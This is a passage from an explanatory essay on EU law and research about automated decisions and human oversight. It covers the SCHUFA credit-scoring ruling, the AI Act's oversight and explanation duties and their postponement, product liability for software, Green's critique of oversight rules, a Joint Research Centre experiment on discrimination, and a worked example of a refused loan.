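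The students had advantages that many victims of automated decisions lack. They all received their results on the same day, could compare them with the grades their teachers had expected, and knew which government to blame. Dutch parents received separate demands for money, and the tax office wouldn't explain them. An outrage deficit of 12 points out of 100 may matter less than whether people can find others who received the same decision. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that an algorithm had rejected only them and others that it had rejected thousands of people like them, then offering both groups a real petition to sign.

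## European law on scores and human oversight

The students in England knew that an algorithm had lowered their grades. A person refused a bank loan may not know whether software or an employee made the decision, and each firm involved may say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed this problem in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

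### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

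The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a ban, so it protects people who have never heard of it. A firm can make such a decision only in three situations:

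- The decision is necessary for a contract between the firm and the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Software alone calculated the score, and a score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant.

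The ruling did not make credit scores illegal, but an agency whose scores have this much influence now needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated how firms use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

### Adding a person who changes nothing

The CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as the decision. It warned that looking only at the bank's refusal would leave a gap in legal protection and let firms get around Article 22. SCHUFA could then have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could have said that the decision was not solely automated because an employee had signed the refusal. Even a bank that admitted the decision was automated could not have explained the score, because lenders generally don't have that information. Treating the score as the decision closes the gap because no human takes part in calculating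 it, whatever the bank's employee does afterwards.

California's SB 1120 requires a qualified professional to make the decision, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how closely the result follows the score. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* notes that it is unclear what "draws strongly" means in practice. The score looks decisive if a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, but it has much less influence if the bank refuses 600 after employees have read the files.

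A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the employees did nothing. An employee who read every file carefully and agreed with an accurate score might also refuse 990 applicants. The test spares applicants from having to prove what the employee was thinking, but it also gives banks a reason to approve a few low-scoring applicants, whether or not those approvals are sensible, to lower their refusal rate and try to escape Article 22.

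The CJEU's reasoning also depended on the case involving two firms and an applicant. It is less clear how that reasoning applies when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision, as the Dutch tax office did. That organisation at least has all the information it needs to explain its decision.

### What an applicant can find out

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on how much a firm must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision,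 and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It might be more useful to tell the customer how much her data would have to change to produce a different result.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A firm can therefore no longer settle the matter by citing secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ. But this also limits the applicant's right, because a judge may see details that are withheld from her.

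Regulators have begun to apply the SCHUFA ruling. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority banned the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's score for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The ban covers only that person's data, so others may have to file their own complaints. The Hamburg authority also applied the SCHUFA ruling to a financial company in 2025.

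### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers software that only advises a person. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the focus on providers doesn't properly address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An employee with two minutes per file may understand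 automation bias but have no time to check the system's output.

**Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system is used to make or assist decisions about them.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision relies on a high-risk system's output and significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the right. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

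These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the start of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The postponed uses include credit scoring (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). As of December 2026, lenders therefore don't yet have to comply with Article 26, nor their suppliers with Article 14.

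The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The article is in a different chapter, so its original date may still apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that defines them. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027.

### When software injures someone

A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or over the internet. An injured person must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

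If an AI misses a brain bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, the directive would let the patient sue the developer instead of having to prove malpractice by the radiologist. Neither the radiologist's mistake nor a term in the hospital's licence leaving final decisions to doctors would reduce what the developer owes the patient. A rule like this could shift some of the blame for the AI's error away from the radiologist.

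The patient would still have to show a defect, and a program that occasionally misses a bleed isn't necessarily defective. The directive makes a defect easier to prove. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

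The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help someone like OQ. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped in some of these cases by making it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to show that a firm's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act* (Grozdanovski, 2025) describes the proposal as "now withdrawn".

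### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. He argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide the required oversight, when most research suggests that they can't do so reliably. Governments often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

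Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. The promise of human review can persuade officials to adopt a program they wouldn't trust to decide alone. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change some decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

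The rules can also move blame to front-line staff. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, who could have investigated more carefully but had not chosen the software.

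Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it:

1. The agency explains in writing why the decision is suitable for an algorithm and why this algorithm is trustworthy.
2. It provides evidence that people can oversee the tool and make better decisions with it. Researchers would usually test it on members of the public first and then on the professionals who would use it.
3. The public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the tool.
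4. If the agency adopts the tool, it keeps monitoring how staff use it.

### A test with recruiters and bankers

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has run the kind of experiment that Green wants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, and a "fair" AI, which used neither characteristic.

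Next, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

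The professionals followed both kinds about equally, whereas effective oversight means rejecting bad advice more often than good advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

The generic AI still influenced them. Without any AI, they chose a woman over a similar man about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this preference. The paper reports that the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), is less clear-cut. In one of its analyses, the reversal was clear only among male professionals. The generic AI also made Italian professionals less likely to choose Italians, although they had shown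 no such bias on their own. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

The longer report also compares how well the chosen applicants did with how well the AI's preferred applicants would have done:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loan repayment, AI's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
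| Correct sums, recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, AI's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The AI did not help the professionals choose better applicants, although following its recommendations would have. These figures probably overstate how well the AI performs, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants it then rated.

The experiment is good evidence that a warning doesn't make people more sceptical of a discriminatory program, a bad sign for rules that rely on awareness. It is weaker evidence about real recruiters, who can interview candidates and check references. The participants saw only a few facts about each applicant, so they had little information they could use to correct the AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness.

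### The best reply to Green

The trials in Colorado and Dane County suggest that people sometimes add something to a program's advice. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The two trials count against Green's starting assumption that oversight will probably fail, but they support his demand for testing, since nobody could have known the results in advance.

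Oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. A paper on the AI Act, also called *Better Together?*, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy. A Dutch parent facing a ruinous repayment needed someone who would listen and could change the decision, even if that person was no better than software at finding mistakes. An experiment that counted only errors would not measure this benefit. But the person must be able to help, and the all-or-nothing rule left Dutch officials with little power to do so.

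The AI Act partly addresses Green's concern about blame by placing its duties on companies and public bodies rather than on individual employees. If a bank leaves oversight to an untrained employee with no authority to approve loans, the bank breaks Article 26. A manager could still discipline the employee, as happened in Detroit, but the employee would have a better defence. However, the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to test the software and its overseers together before using it, which was Green's main demand.

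### One refused loan

Suppose Lena asks a German bank for an €8,000 loan in December 2026. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 88, and the bank's cut-off is 90. Tom, a bank employee, could approve the loan anyway, but he sees the score and refuses. The agency's file wrongly lists an unpaid phone bill. Without that mistake, she would have scored 92.

| What Lena needs | Who owes it | Law | Who holds the evidence |
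|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the phone bill | Agency | GDPR, in force | Agency and phone company |
| Explanation of the score | Agency, if the bank draws strongly on it | GDPR, in force | Agency has the formula, bank has its refusal rate |
| Explanation and review of the refusal | Bank | Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Bank, and agency for the score |
| A trained overseer with real authority | Bank, if it is the deployer | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Bank |
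| Software that an overseer can understand and override | Agency, as provider | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Agency |

Tom personally has no duty to Lena under these laws. She would probably find it simplest to rely on the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit check involves automated processing. She doesn't have to show that software made the whole decision.

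Getting an explanation from the agency could be harder. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's duty to explain depends on how often the bank refuses people with low scores, and only the bank has that figure. Lena would probably need the data protection authority or a court to get it.

The AI Act could bring back the problem that the SCHUFA ruling solved. If the credit agency runs the software and the bank only buys the score, the bank might argue that it isn't the deployer, while the agency might argue that it didn't make the decision. No court has settled this, because the Act's duties don't apply yet.

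The evidence may also disappear. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or settings used. If the agency updates its software in January, it may be unable to reproduce Lena's December score.

If Lena borrows the money elsewhere at an interest rate three percentage points higher, she pays about €240 more in the first year. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover this loss, but the GDPR lets her claim compensation if a breach of its rules caused it. She would have to show that the agency broke those rules and that the bank would have approved her loan with a score of 92. The agency's records could help with the first point and the bank's with the second.

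If Lena suspects discrimination, her own file won't be enough, because she also needs to know how the bank treated similar men. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, covers the technical documents and impact assessments that the AI Act requires. It also lists gaps in the data needed to measure bias as an unsolved problem. Without that data, even an official investigator might not be able to tell whether the score worked against women or only against Lena.
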